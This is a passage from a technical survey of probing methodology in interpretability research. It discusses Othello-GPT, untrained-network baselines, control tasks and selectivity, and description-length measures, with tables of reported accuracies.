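The best-known case of a missed representation comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the lines of opposing discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares such as "A4". The network was never given the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. When they excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from training, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network could not have been relying on memorized games.

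To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes at any layer was 20.4 percent, compared with 26.7 percent on an untrained network. MLP probes reached 1.7 percent on the trained network but only 25.4 percent on the untrained one, so their low error depended on what the network had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

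Neel Nanda suspected that the probes were "too" powerful and that the network's underlying representation was simpler. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes finding neurons in the same network that responded on every other move. One seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black and white take turns, so the neuron's behaviour was the same on every move if he described each disc as the current player's or the opponent's.

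In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". The lowest error rates at any layer in the two papers are below, with the second paper's accuracies converted to error rates.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
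| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The first linear probe failed for the same reason that linear probes fail on XOR. Let a be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let b be +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Then the disc is black exactly when ab = +1. Nanda conjectures that the MLP probe found these two features in the hidden state and combined them. The error rates fit this account. About 47 percent of the squares in these games have a disc on them, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5 percent of the time, close to what both papers found. Empty squares are easy to classify, since a square is empty unless a move has been played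 there or it is one of the four that start out filled. That would also explain why the probe did nearly as well on the untrained network.

Nanda reports that, before this result, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, thought the representation itself was non-linear. Later work supports the linear reading. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) replicated the linear result on newly trained networks, including one with a single layer, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats it as established. Both of the original teams also edited the hidden states and found that the predicted moves changed to match, which is evidence that probing accuracy alone cannot provide.

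Nanda and colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues had released, so both papers probed the same network. The illustrative test from the first section used linear probes, an untrained network as the baseline and a margin of ten percentage points. The network would have failed that test in 2022, when probes on it beat probes on the untrained network by at most 7.4 points at the same layer, but it would have passed easily a year later. The baseline should come from Li and colleagues' figures, because in Nanda and colleagues' paper, probes on an untrained network were right only about 35 percent of the time, well below the 62 percent achieved by always choosing the most common state for a square at that point in the game. The result changed because the researchers labelled the discs differently. "Black" and "white" describe the board as a spectator sees it, whereas the network predicts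 moves for both sides, and swapping the colour of every disc swaps the two sides' legal moves.

The new labels move a step out of the probe and into the labelling, because converting "mine" into "black" requires knowing whose turn it is. In Othello this is harmless, since the turn is almost always clear from the number of moves, and the conversion doesn't help with the difficult part, working out the flips. Relabelling is riskier in general. A researcher who keeps redefining a property until a linear probe succeeds has given the network many chances to pass, and a sufficiently elaborate definition could contain most of the computation.

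Nanda and colleagues doubt that a single correct vocabulary always exists. They imagine a network with a perfect model of physics and a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly. Gravity depends on the square of the distance, so the square may be the more natural quantity for a network that computes gravity. People know the rules of Othello and can work out which descriptions would be convenient, but nobody has such rules for most of what a language model represents. A linear probe that fails on a human category might therefore have succeeded on a slightly different one.

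### Features on a circle

Some properties do not fit along a single direction. Hue, a colour's position on the colour wheel, runs from red through green and blue and back to red. Software often records it as a number from 0 to 1, which puts two nearly identical reds at opposite ends of the scale.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated pictures of cartoon faces and trained linear probes on the hidden states of DINOv3, an image network trained without human labels, to predict how each picture had been drawn. The probes' predictions for skin saturation and brightness correlated with the true values at 0.97 or above. The correlation was 0.93 for skin hue and about 0.82 for eye hue, the lowest of all the colour measurements. When they plotted predicted against true hue, the line bent at both ends, because a weighted sum cannot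 jump from 1 back to 0 as hue does when it completes the colour circle.

If a network stores hue only as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ, and hues are spread evenly, the best linear probe explains 6/π², or 61 percent, of the variance in hue measured as a number from 0 to 1. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.78. If the skin hues were spread evenly, the 0.93 for DINOv3 suggests that its hidden states represent hue with more than these two coordinates.

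If the labels are cos θ and sin θ instead, a linear probe can read both exactly from a point on the circle, and together they determine the hue. A linear probe can also identify any single arc, since one straight line separates an arc from the rest of the circle. If a network placed the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle, a linear probe with seven outputs could identify every day correctly. One with a single output could separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. The linear probe on the modular-division networks likewise only had to identify one of 97 answers, which is why the circular arrangement helped it.

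A probe can still read a property that the model represents as a circle, but the result depends on whether the researcher trains the probe to predict a number, a pair of coordinates or a category.

### Linear readouts from untrained networks

A linear probe can also succeed when the network has learned nothing. Suppose we add a third unit with untrained weights, u = max(0, a + b), to the two units a and b again. The sum 2u − a − b equals 2 when a and b agree and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe can read their product perfectly. Almost any other random weights on a and b would also work. The network still has not learned to compare a and b, but it happens to contain a unit that lets the probe do so.

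Kutluozen and colleagues apply a general version of this, which goes back to work by Rahimi and Recht in 2007. If a network has enough random non-linear units, a linear probe can read almost any smooth function of the input from them. The number of units needed grows in proportion to the number of quantities being read and falls as the tolerated error rises. It also depends on how complicated the function is, so the theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can read every property from a network of any width.

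To find out how wide an untrained network must be for a linear probe to succeed, they simulated a world with two hidden quantities, or latents, each a number between −1 and 1. A fixed random transformation turned each pair into 256 inputs, and a network with one hidden layer turned those into a list of output features. They compared untrained networks, whose weights were random, with networks trained to report the two latents. They measured probe success by the forward R², the share of the variation in the latents that the best linear readout explains, where 1 is perfect. For the untrained networks, it rose steadily with width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100. Beyond that width, the probe's success did not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

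Their main alternative reverses the prediction. Instead of predicting the latents from the features, the reverse R² asks how much of the variation in the features a linear function of the latents can explain:

reverse R² = variance in the features that is linear in the latents ÷ total variance in the features

Suppose 2 of a network's 100 features are exact copies of the latents and the other 98 are unrelated to them, all with equal variance. A linear probe recovers the latents perfectly, so the forward R² is 1. But the latents explain only 2 of the 100 features, so the reverse R² is 0.02. In the simulation, the untrained networks' reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. A network of width 1,024 trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a reverse R² of 0.99, and the same network trained without the penalty had one of 0.78. Both had a perfect forward R². The readout can recover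 a faint signal by using large weights, so penalizing large weights pushes the network to make the signal strong.

Two other diagnostics accompany this one. Spectral concentration takes the directions in which the features vary most, as many as there are latents, and measures the extent to which they are linear functions of the latents. A strict linear representation scores near 1, but the untrained network reached 0.71 at the largest width, so the gap narrowed here too. The second diagnostic is to train the probe under one condition and test it under another, since a probe that relies on accidental features should fail when the conditions change.

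For trained image networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the probes had to recover the positions of all six. DINOv3 lay between the extremes of the simulation:

| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
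| Correlation, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The first two rows use one summary vector for each picture, and the last two use an average over image patches. No twelve numbers could have explained all the variation in the features, so Kutluozen and colleagues also compare the reverse R² with a ceiling, the highest value that any twelve numbers could reach. On the underwater scenes, DINOv3 reached 35 percent of that ceiling and its untrained copy 5 percent. All six vision transformers they tried had a higher reverse R² than their untrained copies. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, two trained networks reached 28 to 36 percent of the ceiling. None of the networks had features that were close to being organized mainly around the properties the researchers had chosen, and there is no obvious reason to expect this of a general-purpose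 network.

The untrained copy's forward R² of 0.33 depends heavily on a setting of the probe. Linear probes of this kind penalize large weights, and the experiment used the same penalty for both networks. Features in the untrained network vary much less, so the probe needs larger weights to read them and the penalty lowers its score more. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each network, the untrained copy's forward R² doubled to 0.66, while the trained network's barely changed, to 0.91. More than half of the apparent benefit of training on this measure had therefore come from the fixed penalty. The untrained copy remained much worse at locating the animals, which are small.

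Other controls show the false positives more clearly. An untrained ResNet-50, reported separately from the transformers, gave a forward R² of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for the trained version. A linear probe on only the scenes' raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, scored 0.995, higher than any network. A weighted sum of pixels is enough to locate a figure in a simple drawing, although finding the lion in a picture file takes a great deal of processing.

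A high reverse R² cannot establish that a network has learned something, because raw pixels can also score highly. Averaged over the two styles of drawn scene, the pixels reached 42 percent of their ceiling, compared with 31 percent for DINOv3's summary vector and 47 percent for its averaged patches. On a standard set of pictures of single coloured shapes, where latents such as position, size and colour account for most of what changes in the image, the pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84. An untrained network can get a similar score by staying close to its input. The results also depend on how researchers encode the latents. Two of six comparisons between trained and untrained networks on such picture sets changed sign when the researchers encoded the same latents differently.

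Low scores are also limited evidence. Kutluozen and colleagues state that a low score rules out only one arrangement, in which the chosen properties line up with the directions that account for most of the variance. A network could represent a property faithfully and still score badly if the property accounts for little variance or lies along a curve such as the hue circle. A single fact in a language model should be expected to score badly. The tense of a sentence, for example, is one of many things a hidden state may carry, so it can hardly account for much of the variance, and a low reverse R² for tense would be poor evidence that the model had not learned it. The diagnostics are better suited to testing whether a set of properties dominates a representation than whether the model knows one of them.

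The experiments cover only image networks and a simulation. Kutluozen and colleagues say the diagnostics would apply unchanged to language models, and name the Othello probes among the published results that others could check. The Othello papers already contain some evidence on the narrower worry about random features. The untrained network had hidden states of 512 numbers, five times the width that was enough in the simulation, yet neither linear nor MLP probes could read the colours of the discs from it. Those colours depend on chains of flips through the game, which makes them a far more complicated function of the input than the simulation's two smoothly varying numbers. An untrained baseline with its own tuned probe therefore helps show how well each property can be decoded because of the network's width alone.

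### Reporting a range of probes

A linear probe can miss what an MLP finds, and either can succeed on untrained features, so one accuracy score from one probe family is a poor summary. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel et al., 2020) proposes reporting how accuracy changes with probe complexity. The title refers to the Pareto frontier, which here is the set of probes that no other probe beats on both simplicity and accuracy. If simple probes reach high accuracy on one representation and only complex probes reach it on another, the first has the better frontier.

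In the Othello experiments, with the labels black, white and empty, replacing a linear probe with an MLP removes most of the error on the trained network but very little on the untrained one. This contrast indicates that training produced something the linear probe cannot decode.

Researchers who use a frontier still have to choose a measure of complexity. They could use the number of weights or hidden units, the rank of the weight matrix, or the size of the penalty on large weights, and these measures don't always order probes the same way. Changing the penalty doubled the score of the untrained DINOv3, even though the number of weights stayed the same. Two frontiers can also cross, with one network ahead for simple probes and the other for complex ones. Researchers then have to decide how much accuracy a given amount of simplicity is worth before they can rank one network above the other.

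A frontier also doesn't determine how complex a probe can be and still show what a model knows. A researcher who counts only linear probes and one who accepts small MLPs can look at the same curve and disagree about whether the Othello network knows where the black discs are. And every point on the curve uses the same labels. A probe trained on "black" and "white" could not have returned the labels "mine" and "yours", whatever its size. The gap between the linear probe and the MLP could only suggest that there was something to look for, and Nanda found the "mine" and "yours" encoding by examining neurons.

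## Control tasks and selectivity

Limiting a probe's rank or its number of hidden units makes it weaker, but doesn't show how much it can still learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this by training the same kind of probe again on the same hidden states, this time with random labels, and comparing the two accuracies. The network cannot have learned the random labels, so the probe has to learn them from its own training data. They call predicting these labels a control task.

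### A random tag for every word

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe receives the hidden state at a word and has to predict whether the word is a singular noun, a past-tense verb, an adjective and so on. The Penn Treebank, the annotated collection of English text they used, has 45 such tags. They build the control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the vocabulary.
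2. Draw a tag at random for each one, using the tag frequencies of real text. If one word in eight of the running text is a singular noun, each entry on the list has a one-in-eight chance of drawing that tag.
3. Label every occurrence of a word with the tag it drew, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe on these labels and test it on held-out sentences, exactly as for the real tags.

Suppose "run" is randomly assigned the adverb tag. It keeps that tag in both "they run" and "a long run". "Walk" may be assigned the preposition tag, so what a probe has learned about "run", or about verbs in general, doesn't help it tag "walk". The probe can succeed only by recognizing each word from its hidden state and memorizing that word's tag.

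Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training data, so memorizing their tags still helps on held-out sentences. This is why each word has the same tag wherever it occurs. If each occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could do better than guessing on new sentences, and a strong probe would score the same as a weak one.

A perfect memorizer still fails on words that never occurred in training. The highest accuracy anyone can expect on the control task is therefore

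ceiling = s + (1 − s) · g

where s is the share of test words that also occur in the training data and g is the accuracy of guessing on the others. With s at 95 percent and g at 10 percent, for instance, the ceiling is 95.5 percent.

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If selectivity is low, the probe could have reached much of its accuracy on the real task by memorizing words, but this doesn't prove that it did. The same MLP might decode the tags directly from the hidden states and memorize words only when the hidden states don't encode the tags.

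### Results on ELMo

ELMo has two recurrent layers, which read the sentence word by word, on top of word vectors computed from spelling. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the hidden states of the lower recurrent layer, using about 40,000 sentences. For part-of-speech tagging, their accuracies in percent include these:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
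| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same MLP with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The five probes are within half a point of one another on the real tags but differ by almost 30 points on the random tags. The large MLP beats the plain linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random ones, so its small advantage on real tags may well come from its greater capacity to memorize. But the linear probe also memorizes a great deal. It gave the correct random tag for 71 percent of the words in held-out text, though researchers often choose linear probes on the assumption that they cannot learn the task.

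Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting probes. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 was the most useful for part-of-speech tagging, since it barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Low-rank weight matrices did the same for linear probes. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also raised selectivity, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary pairings. Weight decay worked only within a narrow range of settings. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, had little effect on tagging. Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, did not consistently make MLPs more selective. It switches off a random share of the probe's inputs and units during training to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but memorizing this control task raises both.

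Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. The Treebank tags it as singular because it is part of a company's name. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detects a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combines them into a category that ELMo does not represent. They did not test this, but one would expect this kind of error from a probe that computes part of the label itself.

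For the task of finding the word that each word depends on, the control has to work in sentences of any length, so each distinct word draws one of three behaviours at random: it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe here is bilinear, meaning that it scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their hidden states' components. It reached 89.0 percent on real dependencies and 82.4 percent on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7 for this probe, but its table lists that figure for the version with dropout.) An MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3 percent on real dependencies and 93.0 percent on the control, a selectivity of −0.7, so it learned the arbitrary rule better than the grammar. An MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9 and 92.0 percent.

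Hewitt and Liang infer from the MLPs' higher accuracy that ELMo encodes some sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot extract. The results with restricted probes support this less clearly. When Hewitt and Liang chose the settings with selectivity in mind, the accuracy of the MLP with one hidden layer dropped to 90.5 percent, below the bilinear probe's 91.0. Only the MLP with two hidden layers stayed ahead, at 92.8, and its selectivity was 3.0. It might be reading non-linear structure or learning some grammar from 40,000 parsed sentences, and we cannot tell which from these figures.

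### Comparing layers, and encoders with random weights

Several earlier studies found that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and added an untrained encoder, a recurrent network with random weights that uses the same word vectors as ELMo. The accuracies on random tags below are the differences between the other two columns, which come from their paper.

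| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer is 0.6 points higher than the second in accuracy but 5.4 points lower in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word, which for most words is almost enough to determine the tag. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore reflect easier access to the words rather than a better representation of grammar.

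This is a reason to doubt the old conclusion, but it doesn't establish the opposite one. From the first layer to the second, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and 6.0 on random tags, so the second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from lower accuracy on the control task. A layer that encoded the identity of words less clearly, and grammar no better, would also be more selective than the one before it, as long as the tags stayed readable. And the reversal doesn't hold for every task. On dependencies, the bilinear probe is more accurate on the first layer (89.7 against 84.5 in this experiment) and slightly more selective (6.7 against 6.2).

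The untrained encoder is a second baseline. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones but keeps the real labels, which a control task would replace. If a probe does as well on random weights as on trained ones, its accuracy is not evidence that the network learned the property in training. Here, accuracy on the random encoder is within 0.3 points of accuracy on ELMo's second layer, but Hewitt and Liang reject the conclusion that the second layer learned nothing about parts of speech. They argue that because words are harder to recognize from that layer, a probe that does equally well there must be relying on something other than the word's identity.

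According to Hewitt and Liang, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman had already found in 2018 that untrained recurrent networks do almost as well as trained ones on this task. When they gave the probes less training data, the trained networks did clearly better. A probe with few labels cannot memorize many words, so it needs hidden states that group words by grammar.

Neither baseline can replace the other. In the earlier example, a network copies the binary digits of a number and a strong probe finds the factors by trial division. A control task would assign each number a random pair of factors. The probe couldn't find these by trial division, and it couldn't rely on memorization because the test numbers never occurred in training. It would therefore fail the control task while getting every real answer right. Its selectivity would be as high as possible even though the network had done none of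 the factoring. A random encoder that preserved the digits would reveal the problem, because the probe would succeed on it too. Control tasks detect probes that memorize, but a probe can also learn a general rule from its labels. Such a probe does better on the real task than on the control, just as it would if the network had learned the rule.

### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, applied both baselines to GPT-2 and got conflicting results. They compared three probes for part-of-speech tagging: a linear probe on the last layer, an MLP on a mixture of all layers, and a trained prompt. For the prompt, they put 200 artificial tokens before the sentence and adjusted them until GPT-2 itself produced the right tag as its next token. They repeated all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Accuracies are in percent.

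| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

The prompt has the worst selectivity of the three but does best on the random-encoder test, because on random weights it is hardly more accurate than always choosing the most common tag, which gives 12.6 percent. Li and colleagues trace this conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. It also depends on the network. When the network's weights were made random, the MLP's accuracy on the random tags fell from 69.6 to 45.7 percent, and the prompt's fell from 74.5 to 7.7 percent.

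Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the network. Hewitt and Liang relied on this when they used control accuracy to compare how easily probes could recognize words from ELMo's two layers. A selectivity figure from one network therefore cannot serve as a general rating of a probe.

It is less clear that the random encoder correctly measures how much a prompt can learn. A linear probe or an MLP does its own computation, but a prompt works through the layers of GPT-2, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why it fails when those layers contain noise. If so, its failure on the random copy is weak evidence about how much it can learn when the layers are intact. On the trained network, it learned arbitrary tags for thousands of words better than the MLP did, so it can memorize.

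Probes on random GPT-2 get at most 48 percent of the real tags right, while the linear probe on Hewitt and Liang's untrained encoder gets 96.3 percent. The tasks and training differ somewhat, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Hewitt and Liang randomized only the recurrent layers and kept ELMo's trained word vectors. Their baseline measures what reading a sentence in context adds to those vectors, whereas randomizing everything measures what all of training adds, which is a much easier test to pass. With either baseline, the probe on the random encoder needs its own settings, as the vision experiment with the doubled score showed.

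### Changing the hidden states instead of the labels

Pimentel and colleagues treat their comparison of BERT with fixed word vectors as a related kind of control. They keep the real labels and put each hidden state h through a control function c, which here replaces it with the fixed vector for the word and so removes the context. They call the difference in mutual information the gain:

gain = I(y; h) − I(y; c(h))

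For parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, it was positive in all eleven, but BERT held at most 12 percent more information than the control. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a contextual model has learned.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that this control and Hewitt and Liang's are equivalent. They begin by splitting a probe's expected loss, in bits, into three parts:

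loss = H(y) − I(y; h) + K

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal predictions and the probe's, which measures how far the probe falls short of an ideal reader. The loss can be low because the hidden states hold much information about the label or because the probe has learned to use it well, so, contrary to what Pimentel and colleagues had claimed, the distinction between the two is meaningful in information theory. For the control task, with random labels r and shortfall K′, the loss splits in the same way. Subtracting one from the other gives

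control loss − real loss = I(y; h) − I(r; h) + (K′ − K) + H(r) − H(y)

The last two terms do not depend on the probe. If the random labels are independent of the hidden states, I(r; h) is zero. Selectivity measured in bits then estimates the information about the real label, up to a constant and the difference between K′ and K. The estimate of Pimentel and colleagues' gain has an error of nearly the same form, which is why the two methods have been called equivalent.

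Setting I(r; h) to zero doesn't fit the control task described above. Once the tags are drawn, a word's random tag depends only on the word, so a hidden state that identifies the word also determines the tag. If the tag and the hidden state were independent, no probe could do better than guessing on the random tags, but Hewitt and Liang's probes got at least 64 percent of them right. An ideal probe with unlimited labels would do about as well on random tags as on real ones, so selectivity would fall to about zero. Selectivity therefore measures how much easier the real tags are to learn than the random ones for a given probe and amount of data, which mutual information does not capture.

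The experiments are also weaker support than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They trained probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings on parts of speech in three languages and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlations between the two were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and bits versions of the same criterion, but those correlations are only 0.06 to 0.18. The more natural reading is that none of the rankings agree much, and that switching from accuracy to bits is enough to reorder the probes. Belinkov, however, cites the paper as showing that the criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

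### How much selectivity is enough

Hewitt and Liang offer selectivity as a guide for choosing and interpreting probes. They do not set a minimum for a good probe, and there is no obvious value to choose. If the illustrative test's margin of ten percentage points is measured from accuracy on random tags, ELMo's first layer passes with a linear probe or an MLP of 10 units but fails with an MLP of 1,000 units, although all three probes get about 97 percent of the real tags right.

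Selectivity values can't be compared across tasks either. The dependency control has only three behaviours, and even the bilinear probe learns it well, which leaves less room for a gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control. On the untrained encoder, the MLP probe for dependencies has a selectivity of −9.0, which can hardly be the amount of information the hidden states hold about grammar, since that amount can't be negative. Selectivity also changes with the number of training sentences and the variety of words in them, both of which affect how much a probe can memorize. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reuses the part-of-speech control but measures codelengths instead of accuracy, which removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.

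Control tasks are still standard. Barez and colleagues put them first in their list of methodological standards for probing and also recommend probes on random representations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original design for its part-of-speech control, assigning one random tag to each distinct word. The factoring probe is a counterexample to Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

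### Labels that belong to a whole sequence

Many current probes predict something about a whole answer or a point in a chain of reasoning, so there is no recurring word to which a random tag could be assigned. Researchers often shuffle the labels among the examples instead. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) does this for probes that sort a model's hidden states into three classes according to the evidence it has for an answer. With real labels, the probes on thirteen models were right 69 to 91 percent of the time. With shuffled labels, the average was 33.2 percent, which is what guessing gives. *Knowing Before Answering* interprets the difference as a sign that the probes depend on meaningful labels. Shuffling is useful for catching errors such as test examples leaking into the training set. But held-out accuracy on shuffled labels stays at chance for any probe, however strong, because random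 labels have no pattern that carries over to new examples, so the check doesn't measure how much of the real task the probe learned by itself.

A shuffle can still be informative if it preserves a pattern that the probe might exploit. In *Refit the Probe*, a paper mainly about deleting what a probe reads, Jiang (2026) trained small networks on sequences in which the right label changes at every step. In one task, the label is the number of brackets currently open. Every symbol opens or closes one bracket, so this number is always odd after an odd number of symbols, and it tends to be small near the start. A probe could do fairly well using only the position in the sequence. Shuffling individual labels would destroy this pattern and make the control too easy to beat.

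Jiang instead keeps each sequence's hidden states but gives it the complete series of labels from another sequence, so the frequency of each depth at each position stays the same. Guessing from position alone gives 24.2 percent accuracy, compared with 9.1 percent for guessing at random among the eleven depths. Over ten shuffles and three trained copies of each network, the control probes averaged between 24.15 and 24.32 percent, while the real probes reached 100 percent. On two other tasks, the control probes also stayed within half a point of the position baseline. Position therefore cannot explain the real probes' success. However, as with other shuffles across examples, a probe that counted the brackets itself would produce the same control result.

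*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* has a similar problem, because hidden states from early in a chain of reasoning lead to the right answer more often than later ones. It uses two controls. The first gives all states at the same position a single random label, as Hewitt and Liang do for words, so a probe can learn the labels by recognizing positions. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed. On the study's ranking measure, selectivity against the shuffle was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 28 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes therefore detect something about individual states beyond their position in the chain.

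A better way to rule out shortcuts is to build test examples on which they fail. In another of Jiang's experiments, the probe identifies the type of the innermost open bracket, which the next closing bracket must match. A classifier that only counted the brackets so far was right 75 percent of the time. Jiang then selected examples with matching counts and matching last four symbols but different answers, which reduced the accuracy of every such classifier to exactly 50 percent. On these examples, probes on the third of four layers were right 96 percent of the time in transformers trained to predict the bracket type, and 54 percent of the time in transformers trained on the same sequences to predict only the depth.

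These depth-trained networks are a more demanding baseline than random weights, since they have learned to process brackets and differ only in what they had to predict. The comparison is still inconclusive about the probe. A network that needs only the depth may discard the bracket types, in which case even a strong probe could not recover them. Jiang also reports that in larger models the contrast disappeared when the networks reached the same accuracy on their own tasks.

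### A fair control for "this statement is true"

Truth is harder to control for than parts of speech. Each statement usually appears only once, so if the labels are random, any probe will score at chance on held-out statements. A closer equivalent to the random tags would be to assign each city a random country. Suppose the real task is to classify sentences such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Japan" as true or false. If the control assigns Lyon to Japan, "Lyon is in Japan" is labeled true in every wording and "Lyon is in France" is labeled false. Researchers would train the probe on some wordings of each claim and test it on others. A probe that learned the city-country pairs from the labels would do well on both tasks, while one that relied on what the network had learned should do much better on the real task.

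A linear probe has an advantage in this task that it lacks in part-of-speech tagging. Whether a city and a country match depends on the pair. If every city and every country appears equally often in true and false statements, and the hidden state holds the two names only as separate features, a linear probe cannot learn either the real map or the control map. A linear probe that succeeds on the real map must therefore be using something the network computed from both names. The control is more necessary for an MLP probe, which can combine the two names itself.

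Control tasks measure only what a probe learns from its labels, so the random geography would not work as a control for a verbalizer. A verbalizer that learned geography before it was given any hidden states would get the actual map right and the random one wrong. It would look highly selective even though its answers came from that earlier training.

Researchers could also leave some cities out of training. On those cities, every probe would fail the random geography, and success on the actual map could not come from a memorized table, though it could still come from other differences between true and false sentences. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether benchmark questions were in a model's training data, has the same problem because the two sets of questions it compares may differ in other ways. It requires both a control task with random labels and the strongest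 classifier that researchers can build from the surface differences between the sets.

For truth, that classifier should have access to the words, the length of the sentence, any negation, and how often the city and the country occur together in ordinary text. Balanced examples can make most of these cues useless, as Jiang's matched brackets did for counts. Co-occurrence is difficult to balance, since people write "Lyon" near "France" because Lyon is in France. A probe that passed all the other controls might still be detecting familiar pairings. To separate familiarity from truth, the test set would need false statements that people often repeat and true ones they rarely write down.

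## Description length as a measure of how accessible information is

A control task shows how much a probe can memorize, but researchers then have two accuracies and no agreed way to weigh them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov replace both with a description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the hidden states, including the bits needed to encode the probe.

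### From accuracy to bits

The sender, Alice (not the Alice of Christiano's essay), has n hidden states, h₁ to hₙ, and their labels, y₁ to yₙ. The recipient, Bob, has only the hidden states, so Alice sends him the labels. If she ignores the hidden states, each label takes log₂ K bits to send, where K is the number of possible labels. That is one bit for past or present tense and about 5.5 bits for a part-of-speech tag.

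Suppose for now that Alice and Bob already share a trained probe, which gives each possible label a probability p(y | h). Alice can then use short codes for labels the probe considers likely and longer codes for the rest. In an ideal code, an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits: one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8 and 0.07 bits for 0.95. No single codeword can be shorter than a bit, but Alice can encode the whole list of labels as one message. The probe's probability for the list is the product of its probabilities for the labels, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

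L = −log₂ [p(y₁ | h₁) × … × p(yₙ | hₙ)] = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Rounding to a whole number of bits adds at most one bit to the whole message. The sum on the right is the probe's cross-entropy loss, added up over all the examples. Ordinary training minimizes this loss, so it also trains the probe to compress the labels. Most software computes the loss with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits.

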